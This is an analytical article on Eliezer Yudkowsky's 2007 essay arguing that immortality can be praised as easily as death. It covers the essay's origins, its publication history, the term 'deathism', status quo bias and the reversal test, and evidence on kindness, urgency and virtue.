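# Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "The Meaning That Immortality Gives to Life"

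## What the essay says and how it came to be written

"The Meaning That Immortality Gives to Life" is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on human rationality and artificial intelligence. It appeared in October 2007 on the blog of the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit he worked for. Yudkowsky was replying to the familiar claim that death gives life its meaning. He answers that anyone who tries can find equally attractive things to say about living forever, and that people who already know what is worth doing need neither kind of encouragement. His own view, stated near the end, is that "life gives meaning to life," not that immortality does.

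Critics of the claim often call it deathism, meaning the view that human mortality is on the whole a good thing, though people who hold this view rarely use the word. Immortality here means a healthy life with no fixed limit, in which a person does not age but could still die. The longevity blog Fight Aging! read Yudkowsky this way when it announced the essay, and defined immortality as "agelessness". Alexandre Erler, on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, similarly argues that people who had stopped ageing would most probably still die of something, such as an accident or a murder. Yudkowsky does not keep strictly to this meaning. In one of his thought experiments a man is forced to live for ever, which is a stronger condition because the man cannot choose to die.

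Yudkowsky wrote as a transhumanist, someone who supports using technology to extend human life, health and abilities beyond their present limits. In *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism* (2007), he defined transhumanism as "loving life without special exceptions and without upper bound". The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, focused on the Singularity rather than longevity. By the Singularity, Yudkowsky meant the creation of minds smarter than human, which could then improve themselves further. Five weeks before the essay, the institute held a two-day conference in San Francisco on "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity" (Tyler Emerson, *The Singularity Summit 2007*, 2007).

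### The argument in order

The essay opens with a debate Yudkowsky attended between William Hurlbut, a physician who works on bioethics, and Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who wants to reverse ageing. Hurlbut spoke of "the meaning that death gives to life" and said that life without death would be empty. In the comments session, Yudkowsky objected that Hurlbut had made no comparable effort to work out what meaning immortality would give. In the essay, he extends this complaint to philosophers in general, arguing that they have worked hard to find good things to say about death but have hardly tried with immortality. He concludes that their one-sided writing mostly reflects where they put their effort and is "scant reason" to fear longer lives.

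He explains the imbalance in two ways. If a baseball bat hit everyone on the head once a week, he writes, philosophers would soon find benefits in it: the blows toughen us, make lesser pains less frightening and make the days between more enjoyable. But people who are not being hit do not volunteer for it. His second explanation, which concerns literature, is that most authors who write about immortality expect to die, "and their grapes are accordingly sour", like those of Aesop's fox, who decides that the fruit he cannot reach is not worth having.

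Yudkowsky then imagines that Hurlbut's worst fear comes true. Hurlbut has to live forever, in good health, with his IQ rising by one point a year. Yudkowsky supposes that Hurlbut would eventually stop looking for terrible things to say about his situation and start looking for nice ones. He supports this guess about one man's psychology only with a remark about human nature.

In most of the rest of the essay, Yudkowsky tries to do that job for Hurlbut. He takes a thought that people offer in praise of death and pairs it with one an immortal might offer instead. He had once met a woman who said kind things to people immediately because she might not see them again. An immortal could reason that you are bound to meet everyone again someday, so you had better speak kindly to them. To the immortal, mortality would look alarming, since people who never expect to return to a restaurant in another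 state have no reason to tip. Yudkowsky jokes that the horror of having unlimited time for kindness should send us out in front of trucks, and that the horror of never meeting again should send us to Alcor, an organisation that preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

The essay also gives immortals a reason not to put things off. While mortals tell each other to take up the flute or go hang-gliding today because tomorrow may never come, Yudkowsky's immortals say that they will have to learn linear algebra eventually, so putting it off saves no work.

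Yudkowsky borrows from Tolkien to discuss the future of humanity. Gandalf, the immortal wizard of *The Lord of the Rings*, warns his companions against thinking only of a passing age of the world. Yudkowsky reverses the advice, suggesting that perhaps mortals should think only of their own generation, leave the world in good order for their children and not meddle further. People who live on will face the consequences of what they do, and he asks whether that is not just as much a call to action. When he tells people about the Singularity, many of them ask whether it will really happen in their lifetimes, as if the universe would end when they died. He therefore suggests, half-seriously, that anyone who wants something done about global warming should urge people to sign up with Alcor.

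The last pair is about being a better person. A mortal life can have a beginning, a middle and an end, and then be done, like a painting on a stand. An immortal's effort is never finished or flawless, but always improving. Yudkowsky finds this thought equally beautiful and suggests that being "equally scary" may be an advantage.

Yudkowsky then stops arguing for one side over the other. He calls all these arguments, on both sides, "excuses to be virtuous" and says nobody should need one. He had told the woman that her thought was beautiful and that he hoped she would keep acting on it even if the threat of death one day lifted. He likewise advises readers that once they can see what good conduct would help to excuse death, or immortality, they should do it without the excuse. If the essay has an object, he writes, it is to show "the ease of finding beautiful thoughts just about anywhere".

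Yudkowsky states his own positive view in only a few lines. He says that the object of friendship is friendship and the object of learning is learning, and that any particular meaning death or immortality gives to an act is a fine point, like the landscape behind the Mona Lisa's smile. He suspects that immortals would not think much about the meaning of immortality, just as he, who can hear, rarely ponders the meaning of hearing, while people in the Deaf subculture may well ponder deafness. As he puts it, "Only clouds must be searched for silver linings." He ends by suggesting that the subject may interest only those who were born mortal.

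Yudkowsky explicitly rejects the idea that immortality is what gives life meaning, although the title could suggest that he is arguing for it. He also doesn't make a full case that longer lives are better. He does not discuss whether an endless life would grow boring, how crowded the world would become or who would get the treatment, and his general argument for more life is in *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism*. If the pairs succeed, they show that endless life can be praised as easily as death, so the praise does not help anyone choose between them. His conclusion is also neutral between the two, because if life supplies its own meaning, a life of eighty years has it too.

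### The debate with Hurlbut

Yudkowsky doesn't say when or where the debate took place, but a good candidate is the Future Salon, a regular public meeting about technology and the future, in Palo Alto on Friday 20 July 2007. The events site Upcoming listed Hurlbut and de Grey together for that evening, with a presentation from each followed by questions. According to an earlier listing by the organiser, finnern (2007), these evenings usually had free entry and an hour of drinks and introductions, then talks and discussion from seven until nine or later. This format would have allowed time for the "comments session" in which Yudkowsky says he spoke.

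De Grey chaired the Methuselah Foundation, a charity that works against ageing, and had a plan called Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence. It sorts the damage that builds up in an ageing body into seven classes and proposes a repair for each. The repairs need not be perfect, as long as they improve quickly enough to keep the total damage below the level that causes disease. De Grey called the necessary rate of improvement "longevity escape velocity". The investor Peter Thiel had pledged up to $3.5 million to the research. Hurlbut taught at Stanford, had studied theology and medical ethics after his medical training, and had sat since 2002 on the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush. He thought de Grey too optimistic about the biology. According to Upcoming, his ethical worries were about relations between the generations, what having a body means for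 "the pace and purpose of our lives", and perhaps the continuing evolution of the species. The phrase about pace and purpose is fairly close to the claim that Yudkowsky heard.

Two people who attended left accounts. Anne C., whose report Fight Aging! excerpted in *The Argument from Personal Incredulity*, says de Grey began by describing two refusals he often met. Some people will not consider whether defeating ageing is feasible because they think it plainly undesirable, and others will not consider whether it is desirable because they think it plainly not feasible. Michael Anissimov, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Look Back at Deathism*, remembered a room full of transhumanists and almost felt sorry for Hurlbut, who was "so sincere and honest". Anissimov had no sympathy for Hurlbut's position, so the compliment deserves some weight. It also suggests that Yudkowsky's charge that Hurlbut had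 made no "sincere effort" to think about immortality is better read as a complaint about one-sided work than about bad faith.

Neither excerpt mentions Yudkowsky. The Palo Alto evening is probably the one he recalls, since the speakers, the format and the season fit, but nothing confirms it.

### The lunch discussion

Yudkowsky met the woman who immediately spoke kindly on another occasion, which he also described in *How to Seem (and Be) Deep*, a blog post that another post linked to by 26 October 2007. The occasion was a lunch discussion group in Silicon Valley that met to talk about death. People spoke about relatives and friends who had died and what they thought about their own deaths, and he found it the most honest such lunch he had attended. He was the only transhumanist there and took care not to be obnoxious about it. The blog post gives his reply to the woman in nearly the same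 words as the essay.

The baseball bat comparison comes from the same lunch. A man had named some benefit of death, which Yudkowsky could no longer recall, and Yudkowsky answered by comparing death to a weekly blow on the head with a bat. In this version he adds that someone already immortal would refuse to die for that benefit. In the essay, he says that people who aren't being hit would turn down the bat, but leaves the reader to apply the point to immortals.

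Afterwards several people told Yudkowsky that he was deep, and the post is mainly about why. His explanation is that "death gives meaning to life" is a stock response, which listeners complete and applaud without having to think. His own replies were unfamiliar to them and yet only one step away from what they already believed. He had not thought them up on the spot. Whenever someone justifies an existing condition X by its benefit Y, he runs through a set of questions that he says are nearly as automatic as breathing:

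- Is this the naturalistic fallacy, which here means treating a thing as good because it is natural?
- Is it status quo bias, a preference for the present state of things because it is the present state?
- Could we get Y without X?
- If we had never heard of X, would we take it on in order to get Y?

Yudkowsky in effect asked the woman the question about getting Y without X when he hoped that her kindness would outlast the threat of death. He admits that transhumanists also have a stock thought, that death is "a pointless tragedy which people rationalize". This slightly weakens the essay's argument, because people can recite an unfamiliar formula as thoughtlessly as a familiar one, and a reply is not sound just because it surprised the people at the table.

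### Where the text has stood

According to its original address, which Fight Aging! preserved in its notice, the essay appeared on the Singularity Institute's blog on 14 October 2007. It has moved several times since. After a link to it broke, readers commenting under *How to Seem (and Be) Deep* pointed first to a copy on the website Accelerating Future and then, when that disappeared, to the Internet Archive. The essay is now on LessWrong, the community blog that holds most of Yudkowsky's writing. The person who put it there explained in a comment that the original host was down, and that they had added the essay to Yudkowsky's account by request and backdated it, so its displayed date is not evidence that it first appeared there. A commenter disputing the essay's aside about nuclear power and global warming called it a 13-year-old post, so the LessWrong copy dates from about 2020 at the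 latest.

The essay is missing from the *Site Map* on Yudkowsky's personal website and from the page there that collects his Singularity essays, although *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism* is on both. When a post at The New Atlantis suggested that life without a fixed end would turn farcical, a commenter answered with a short list of "standard transhumanist replies" and put "The Meaning That Immortality Gives to Life" first.

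### The word "deathism"

Yudkowsky doesn't use the word "deathism" in either piece, but it was already in use among people who hoped to live indefinitely. Mike Perry's *Deconstructing Deathism*, first published in the periodical *Physical Immortality* at the end of 2004, defines it as the view that one's death is inevitable and final and that one should see this in a positive light. Three years before Yudkowsky's remark about grapes, Perry explained the view with Aesop's fox. The deathist, he wrote, holds that the grapes are out of reach "but sour anyway, so not to worry". Fight Aging! wrote of "deathist bioethicists" in its report on the Palo Alto debate, and the Lifeboat Foundation's *Killing Deathist Cliches* (2013) argued against the same claim about death and meaning. A LessWrong post from around 2014 was titled "A defense of Senexism (Deathism)", with the critics' word in brackets.

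Perry was answering an essay by George Hart, who had written that "life can have meaning only if it must end" and that a life, like a book, needs a beginning, a middle and an end. Perry attacks the comparison, arguing that to appreciate a book properly you have to think it over after finishing it, and the dead cannot do that with their lives. Yudkowsky later responded to thoughts like Hart's by presenting another thought alongside them.

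Perry also disputes Hart's argument that an immortal must eventually want to die, because anything that remains possible through infinite time is certain to happen. He replies that this follows only if the yearly chance of wanting to die stays fixed. If the chance of a serious wish to die starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every century, the yearly chances add up to a finite total, and the probability that the immortal ever has the wish is about 77 per cent. That probability falls to 52 per cent if the chance halves every 50 years, and to 35 per cent if it halves every 30.

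Hart also worried that an immortal's early memories would shrink to nothing compared with the later ones, so that the person who began the life would in effect be dead. Perry proposes that the immortal set aside time for reviewing the past and give the nth century of life a share of c(1/(n + c − 1) − 1/(n + c)) of that time, where c is any positive number. The shares never add up to more than the whole, however many centuries there are, and no century's share shrinks as new ones arrive. With c = 10, the first century gets roughly a tenth of the time and the fortieth about 0.4 per cent.

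These sums are enough to show that Hart's "certain" does not follow, but not that a wish to die would fade at any such rate. For that, Perry relies on the hope that immortals would work at the problem and get better at it.

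## Is praise of death a rationalisation?

Yudkowsky's baseball bat carries two arguments, which the essay runs together in two sentences. One is about evidence, and is meant to show that praise of death is a poor guide to whether death is good:

1. People find benefits in any harm that they cannot escape.
2. Nobody has been able to escape death.
3. So people would praise death even if it were bad, and their praise says little about its worth.

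The other is about choice, and is meant to show that the benefits are not worth the price:

4. Someone free of a harm would not take it on for the sake of its benefits.
5. Someone free of death would likewise refuse to die for the benefits that people find in it.
6. So those benefits do not make death worth having.

### How much the praise is worth

Invented numbers can illustrate the argument about evidence. Suppose someone thinks death is equally likely to be good or bad for people, and that the chance of people praising death is 95 per cent if it is good and 90 per cent if it is bad but inescapable. Hearing the praise should raise this person's probability that death is good from 50 per cent to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 per cent. Hearing it from ten people adds little more evidence, because whatever leads one of them to praise death probably leads the others to do so too.

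The result depends almost entirely on the assumed 90 per cent chance that people would praise death if it were bad but inescapable. If that chance were only 30 per cent, the same praise would raise the probability that death is good to 76 per cent. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires that people very reliably find good in what they cannot avoid. But people have longed to escape death, or denied that it was the end, at least as readily as they have praised it. A commenter under *How to Seem (and Be) Deep* pointed out that the story of Gilgamesh, the story of Eden, Christianity and Islam are all about a yearning for immortality.

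The calculation also covers only the fact that people praise death, not their reasons, which one can examine without knowing why anybody came to hold them. One participant in the same comment thread, who thought mortality was the best thing about life, complained that the others were treating this view as a symptom when it was an idea that could be right or wrong. The complaint is fair, because explaining why people hold a belief does not refute it. For example, the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would stop being worth living, and whether his argument is sound does not depend on his motives.

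Yudkowsky predicts that Hurlbut would change sides once "sentenced to life". If so, an immortal's praise of endless life, including the praise Yudkowsky writes on the immortals' behalf, would be worth as little as a mortal's praise of death. Yudkowsky seems to accept this when he calls the arguments on both sides excuses.

### Menstruation and labour pain

In December 2010 a LessWrong reader offered menstruation as a possible counterexample to Yudkowsky's argument, a real case to compare with the imaginary bat. About half of humanity goes through this painful experience roughly once a month for a large part of life, the reader wrote, so if Yudkowsky were right there ought to be deep-sounding sayings about why it is good. The reader found two lists of its benefits, but the benefits were fairly practical, neither list claimed that they outweighed the drawbacks, and the reader had seldom heard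 anyone repeat them. The reader suggested that disgust might have kept philosophers away from the subject, or that seeing the other half of the population live perfectly well without periods might have kept everyone sane. The post added that Yudkowsky's supporters ought not to suppress the possible counterexample.

Some commenters thought menstruation was no counterexample. One quoted a text that called a period a rite of passage and "the miracle that allows you to create life", which is the sort of saying Yudkowsky would predict. Others questioned whether menstruation was a fair test, since the pain varies widely and many women have little of it. Hormonal contraceptives can also prevent periods altogether, so the harm is no longer inescapable. One commenter suspected that most of the praise had appeared only after periods became preventable, and another replied that nobody had any reason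 to discuss the question before then.

The case somewhat weakens premise 1, at least in its strong form. For most of history women could do little about menstrual pain, yet no body of philosophy praising it comes to mind. The reader's second explanation may be the most useful part of the post. If some people visibly don't suffer a harm, everyone can see what life without it is like. Nobody has ever seen a person who does not have to die, so death may attract more rationalising than menstruation does. But the bat example then supports a claim about universal harms, not about "any harm".

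Commenters also brought up pain in childbirth. The Bible treats it as a punishment for Eve's sin and, as one commenter noted, doesn't try to explain why it is good for the woman. People can evidently make sense of an inescapable harm without finding a benefit in it. Another commenter said that a very big movement opposed pain relief when it arrived in the nineteenth century, on the grounds that the pain was natural and imposed by God.

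That overstates the religious part. James Young Simpson, the Edinburgh obstetrician who began using ether and then chloroform in labour in 1847, published a pamphlet that year answering religious objections. But the historian A. D. Farr found very few objectors in the writings of the period, and concluded that the story of widespread religious opposition was largely a myth. Doctors resisted more, mostly out of concern for safety. At least one of them, though, praised the pain itself, much as Yudkowsky's philosophers praise death. Charles Meigs, a professor of obstetrics in Philadelphia, told Simpson he regarded labour pain as a desirable and healthy sign of the body's vital force.

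Still, Meigs doesn't fit the bat analogy well. He defended a pain he would never feel, just as it was becoming avoidable. Attachment to the way things had always been explains this better than consolation does.

### Sour grapes and the "pro-aging trance"

Yudkowsky calls the consolation sour grapes, and accuses modern authors who write about immortality of it. A reader commenting on the essay agreed, citing the Culture, the far-future society in Iain M. Banks's novels, where most people choose to die after a time. The same reader offered Peter F. Hamilton's *Commonwealth Saga* as an exception. Its people are in effect immortal, and although this has a few drawbacks, such as rather stagnant politics, the story leaves no doubt that it is worth it. Hamilton presumably expects to die too, so expecting to die can incline authors to sour grapes without making it inevitable.

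De Grey, Hurlbut's opponent in the debate, makes a similar diagnosis in *Old People Are People Too*, where he calls it the "pro-aging trance". Until recently, he argues, every qualified expert thought ageing far too complex to postpone by much within the lifetime of anyone now alive. It made psychological sense, then, for people to persuade themselves that ageing was for the best and put it out of their minds rather than spend their lives preoccupied with a grisly fate. This differs slightly from sour grapes, because people are trying to escape fear rather than the desire for something they can't have.

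De Grey offers a historical parallel in reply to Daniel Callahan, a bioethicist then aged 77, who had called the death of his own infant child a tragedy but not the death of his mother at 86. Until 1800, de Grey says, at least 40 per cent of babies died before their first birthday, and society largely accepted it. Babies were no less human then, but people could let themselves see the deaths as tragic only once they were able to prevent them. The parallel illustrates well how people's sense of tragedy follows what medicine can do. But accepting a loss is different from calling it a blessing, and de Grey cites no one who praised infant mortality.

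Callahan answered that an "anti-aging trance" would be no better. People afraid of dying have a motive to believe that science will save them, just as people resigned to dying have a motive to believe that it should not. He also said he saw benefits for younger generations in the deaths of old people, including his own. This is a claim about other people, and one can check it against facts about careers, wealth and political power without asking whether Callahan was consoling himself.

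De Grey is familiar with this kind of reply. When he suggests that gerontologists call the defeat of ageing infeasible because their funding depends on a sceptical public, bioethicists tell him that bad reasons for saying something do not rule out valid ones. He complains that they have nothing else to say. Their point is logically sound, though, and a charge of bias can't settle the argument for either side.

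Yudkowsky combined the bat, the grapes and the fear in chapter 39 of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel he serialised online from 2010. Harry, who was brought up on science, argues with the elderly headmaster, Dumbledore. In Harry's version, the bat is a truncheon and the blows come once a month. He says outright that no one can do anything about them, a condition the essay leaves unstated. He also says that in a place where nobody had heard of death, anyone who proposed that people should grow old and cease to exist would be put in an asylum. According to Harry, Dumbledore calls death good because he is so afraid of it that he has to numb the pain.

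Dumbledore gently denies that he is rationalising, and Yudkowsky has given him a reason to, since the character believes in an afterlife and expects to rejoin friends who have died. Harry thinks people invent such beliefs to comfort themselves. Even so, Dumbledore's calm follows from his factual beliefs. To change his mind, Harry would have to show him that the dead are gone, and Harry spends much of the conversation trying to do this.

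### Would an immortal volunteer?

The argument about choice is that people who did not have to die would refuse death if it were offered to them for its supposed benefits. This argument does not depend on anyone's motives for praising death, and there is some evidence for it. De Grey remarks that it is hard to find healthy people of any age who will volunteer to die tomorrow. Ronald Bailey, a science journalist who took part in the same exchange, quoted an admission by the President's Council on Bioethics, on which Hurlbut sat, that if treatments to slow ageing became effective, cheap and fairly painless, "the vast majority of us would surely opt to use them".

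The first of two difficulties is that refusing something from a position of comfort may itself be status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, illustrate this bias with a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers asked all of them to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with the reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose what they already had and 5.7 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3 per cent chose what they had and only 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable service.

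Mortals and immortals could be like these customers, each turning down the other's condition. If so, an immortal's refusal to become mortal is no better evidence than a mortal's reluctance to become immortal. Yudkowsky asks, among other things, whether other people are showing status quo bias, but he does not ask this about his immortal.

The other difficulty is what the immortal is asked to accept. In the version of the bat analogy that Yudkowsky told at the lunch, the immortal refuses to die in exchange for some benefit. Healthy mortals would also refuse to die today, yet many of them think it good that they will die eventually. The benefits people claim for death are supposed to come during life, from knowing that it will end. A fair offer to an immortal would therefore be a limit on their life, perhaps a distant one, in return for whatever the limit adds to the years before it. It is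 much less obvious that everyone would decline that offer. One LessWrong commenter said that death would be good even for beings like Tolkien's elves, who do not suffer from it. Tolkien called death the gift of men and had his elves envy it, though Yudkowsky could answer that Tolkien also expected to die and so may have been rationalising.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord devised a check for status quo bias that can be used without observing any immortals. It applies to any quantity that can go up or down. If someone thinks that raising the quantity would have bad consequences overall, they ask whether lowering it would be good. If the answer is again no, that person has to explain why the present level can't be improved in either direction. Without an explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias. They reason that only a few of a quantity's possible values are local optima,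 meaning values from which a small move either way makes things worse, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present value were one of them.

LessWrong's entry on the test uses lifespan as its example. Someone might think it would be bad for people to live to 160 instead of 80, say because the world would be overcrowded. Crowding would ease if everyone died at 40, but hardly anyone would welcome that. Overcrowding therefore cannot be the whole objection, and the objector needs a reason why 80 is about right.

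Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the reversal test's verdict is less definite when the change is very large, because a wide range of values may quite plausibly contain an optimum. Suppose, for illustration, that the current lifespan is 80 years, the best is 100, and things get worse by one unit for each year above or below the best. A lifespan of 80 is then 20 units worse than the best, while 160 and 40 are both 60 units worse. Someone who rejects both doubling and halving the current lifespan is right and shows no bias, but the same person ought to welcome 85. Small changes test for bias better, since anyone who rejects both 75 and 85 is committed to an optimum within a few years of the current lifespan. The test is weakest for a life with no limit, which is what Yudkowsky was writing about.

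The President's Council on Bioethics came close to applying the reversal test to its own position. In its 2003 report, *Beyond Therapy*, the council asked whether, if too long a life loses some of its worth, people had already gone too far and should undo some of the past century's gains in lifespan. It said it would not favour this, but also that it did not consider the present lifespan ideal. Bostrom and Ord reasonably complain that the council dropped the subject there.

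One commenter under *How to Seem (and Be) Deep* does pass the test. The commenter felt that human lives were already too long and that technology might usefully shorten them, because having many chances at a goal makes each one matter less. The same commenter later had no objection to thousand-year lives, provided people first thought up a new kind of life to fill them. That is harder to reconcile with wanting lives shorter than eighty years.

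Others can try to explain why the present lifespan is best. Callahan wrote that nature "knew what it was doing" when natural selection led people to age and die. De Grey replied that gerontologists almost unanimously reject this account. In their view, natural selection produced organs, above all the brain, that depend on very long-lived cells, and damage in those cells inevitably builds up. Bostrom and Ord answer more generally that evolution favours traits that leave more descendants, whether or not those traits make anyone's life go better. An objector may do better to point to the burdens of making the change or the risk of irreversible consequences, and Bostrom and Ord accept that such arguments sometimes succeed.

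To deal with them, Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test. In the lifespan version, pollution is about to cut healthy life from 80 years to 60, and a treatment that slows ageing would bring it back to 80. Most people would want the treatment. Years later the pollution starts to clear, and healthy life will rise to 100 unless someone intervenes. Bostrom and Ord ask whether anyone would then want to keep the pollution, or take up heavy smoking, to stay at 80. If not, it seems that 100 years was acceptable all along, costs and risks included. The example is persuasive, though this may be partly because holding the figure down would now mean actively harming people. They admit that the two situations may differ in this way, and confine their claim to consequences.

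Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that they still claim too much. He argues that their description of the test needs changing, that the burden of proof it creates needs clarifying, and that they overlook a way of meeting that burden. He also thinks the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose. He is criticising their main example, raising human intelligence, but the point about burden of proof matters for lifespan as well. A person who can't say why 80 years is best has failed to justify a preference. The cause might be bias, or the person might be unsure what a much longer life would do to people and be unwilling to risk it.

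Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are, and assume that they would have gained enormously. In one reply, Clarke agrees that they would probably have learned to live longer, and counts this in favour of the change. But people in pre-industrial societies today appear to be at least as happy as people in industrial ones, so he sees no good reason to think the longer lives would have been happier.

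## Do kindness, urgency and virtue depend on death?

Whatever leads people to say that death gives meaning to life, they may still be right, and whether they are depends on what they mean. A commenter called g, writing under *How to Seem (and Be) Deep*, separated three claims:

- Some of the things people find meaningful have the meaning they do partly because people die.
- Life has meaning at all only because of death.
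- The prospect of imminent death makes some people think better about their priorities.

g was replying to another commenter, Laura, who had asked what "till death do you part" would mean without death. g thought that death probably does colour such things, but that this gave little reason to disagree with Yudkowsky. As for priorities, g called dying a "rather drastic way" of improving them.

Yudkowsky addresses all three claims, though unevenly. His four pairs of thoughts are mostly about how people behave, so they bear on the claim about priorities. He grants that death may affect the meaning of particular acts, but calls these meanings "secondary shades". He denies in two short sentences that life needs death to have meaning. The pairs can't refute that larger claim on their own, but they weaken it if an immortal would have equally good reasons to live well.

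### Kindness

The woman at the lunch was kind to people right away because she might not meet them again, whereas Yudkowsky's immortal is kind because they will surely meet people again. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, supports the immortal's reasoning up to a point. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they meet only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

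Now suppose that after every meeting there is a chance p of another, and that both follow a strategy that never forgives: cooperate until the other person defects, then defect for good. Someone who keeps cooperating can expect 3 + 3p + 3p² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − p). Someone who defects gets 5 now and 1 at each later meeting, or 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p), which simplifies to p ≥ 1/2.

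With a 90 per cent chance of meeting again, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. If there is only a 20 per cent chance, as there might be in an out-of-state restaurant, defection is worth more, at 5.25 compared with 3.75 for cooperation.

Mortals can easily meet this condition. Two people with a one-half chance of meeting again after each encounter will meet only twice on average, yet they have enough reason to cooperate. For colleagues who meet every week, a 1 per cent yearly risk of death lowers the chance of another meeting by only about 0.02 percentage points, so a change of job is far more likely to end their meetings. Immortality would add most to dealings between strangers, but only if they met again soon enough for either to care. Even a long future doesn't guarantee cooperation, because if both people always defect, neither gains by changing alone.

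Yudkowsky's reversal also loses one part of the woman's thought, the reason to speak now. The immortal has a reason to be kind but none to hurry, and delay seems to lead to more delay. In *Lost time undermines return behavior*, Hagen and O'Brien (2025) asked 1,000 American adults to think of two friends they felt equally close to. They had last texted one about a week earlier, on average, and the other about a year earlier. Each person then chose between texting one of these friends a fun hello and doing a longer, more boring task alone. Of those offered the recent friend, 63 per cent chose to text, compared with 46 per cent of those offered the neglected one. In a similar experiment with 200 students, those who had thought of a neglected friend were also less happy afterwards (3.44 against 4.28 on a seven-point scale).

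Everyone in these experiments was mortal, so expecting to die is not enough to make people as prompt as the woman was. But an immortal who had let a century go by might find the text even harder to send.

### Urgency

Yudkowsky pairs the mortal's call to learn the flute today with the immortal's thought that they will have to learn linear algebra eventually. That thought gives an immortal a reason to start now only if they really do have to learn it. Nobody has to learn the flute, so an immortal who puts it off today can put it off tomorrow for the same reason. The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl thought this was true of everything, and wrote that immortals "could legitimately postpone every action forever".

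Trisel (2015), in *Does Death Give Meaning to Life?*, replies that Frankl overstates his case. Someone in agony in a wrecked car needs help now, however long they will live. Trisel also cites the philosophers Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, who point out that a visitor can't wait too long to see a crumbling landmark. The philosopher Rivka Weinberg, in *Death is Overrated*, gives everyday examples: children grow up, a wedding needs its band on the day, and you have to ask the girl out before she leaves the train station. Weinberg concludes that the pressure comes from time and doesn't require death.

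Deadlines do seem to matter, even for pleasures. Shu and Gneezy (2010), in *Procrastination of Enjoyable Experiences*, gave 64 undergraduates certificates for cake and a drink at a café, half valid for three weeks and half for two months. Ten of the 32 students with three weeks used theirs, compared with two of the 32 with two months. These are small numbers, but a gap this wide would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. According to The National's *A message to you*, the students with two months thought they had the better deal, and said afterwards that they had kept meaning to go. *#80 Someday Never Comes*, a summary of the research, also reports that people visiting a city for two weeks saw more of its sights than people who had lived there for a year.

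This evidence counts against the thought about linear algebra, because people with more time did less. But it is only weak evidence that death motivates people. The students with two-month certificates were just as mortal as the others, and a deadline three weeks away got people to the café. Death is usually decades away and has no set date. Trisel thinks that most people live under an "illusion of immortality", partly because they don't know when they will die, and that death cannot motivate them while they are under this illusion.

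To remove the uncertainty, Trisel imagines that everyone is born with a fixed date of death on one arm, and suspects that lives would on average be more meaningful. Such dates might well lead more people to play the flute, but they could be bad for kindness. If two people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma know which meeting will be their last, each has reason to defect at it. Since both can foresee this, neither has anything to lose by defecting at the meeting before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting. Not knowing when they will die helps them cooperate, because they can't tell which meeting will be the last.

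### Care for the future

The third pair contrasts a mortal's duty to the next generation with an immortal's own stake in the consequences. Yudkowsky's reversal works better here than in the other pairs, because a person who expects to be alive in 200 years has a selfish reason to care about the climate then, as well as any unselfish reasons a mortal would have.

The strength of the selfish reason depends on patience as well as lifespan. An immortal who values each year's benefits 3 per cent less than the previous year's will count a benefit 200 years away at about a quarter of 1 per cent of its full worth. Distant selves may also feel like strangers. One commenter under *How to Seem (and Be) Deep*, who favoured very long lives, reported a strong emotional connection to tomorrow's self but almost none to a self unimaginably far in the future.

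As evidence that mortals are short-sighted, Yudkowsky cites the people who asked him whether the Singularity would happen in their lifetimes. Experiments on thinking about death lend this little support. Kelley and Schmeichel (2015), in *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting*, reported that people who had just written about their own death were more willing to wait for a larger sum of money than people who had written about dental pain. If so, facing death makes people more patient, the opposite of what Yudkowsky would expect.

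Tunney and Raybould (2022), in *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting*, registered their plan in advance and repeated the experiment with 189 people. That was enough to detect an effect as large as the original one, but they found no reliable difference, and the slight trend went in the opposite direction. Neither result is strong evidence about care for later generations, since people were making choices about their own money over a period of months.

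### Virtue

The last pair contrasts a life that ends like a finished painting with an effort that never ends. Few deaths complete a life in that way. Trisel quotes the sociologist Deborah Carr, who observes that Americans typically die after a long and often debilitating illness. Weinberg adds that a story can have shape without an ending, and suggests that an endless life might be like a serial or, if you keep it exciting enough, a soap opera.

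A better objection is that some virtues need death. Leon Kass, who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics when Hurlbut joined it, wrote that "the immortals cannot be noble", because they cannot give up their lives for anything. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum made the related point that justice is urgent because people really need the things it distributes. Trisel accepts weaker versions of both. Immortals who were starving would still need food, but sending it would be less urgent. An immortal soldier who dived on a grenade would be brave, but would sacrifice less than a mortal one and save his comrades only from injury. Likewise, an immortal who volunteered for two years would not be giving up part of a limited life, as a mortal would.

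These comparisons assume people who cannot die. People who don't age but can still die would give up a smaller share of their lives in small sacrifices, but more years by dying for others. Suppose such a person has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in any year, and so on average another 2,000 years to live. Two years of volunteering would take 0.1 per cent of that time, compared with 4 per cent for someone who ages and has 50 years left. The ageless soldier who dives on the grenade would give up 40 times as many years as the one who ages, but may also save 40 times as many for each comrade.

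Even where death makes people more heroic, it's hard to count this in death's favour. Trisel gives the example of the doctors and nurses who fought Ebola. Their work meant more because they risked their lives to save others, but nobody would want to keep Ebola so that people could go on being heroes.

Trisel also thinks that people can add meaning to their lives by overcoming death, as Plato did when his works outlasted him. But an immortal Plato who had written the same works despite terrible headaches would also have overcome an obstacle, as Trisel grants, so mortality is one of many difficulties that can add meaning in this way.

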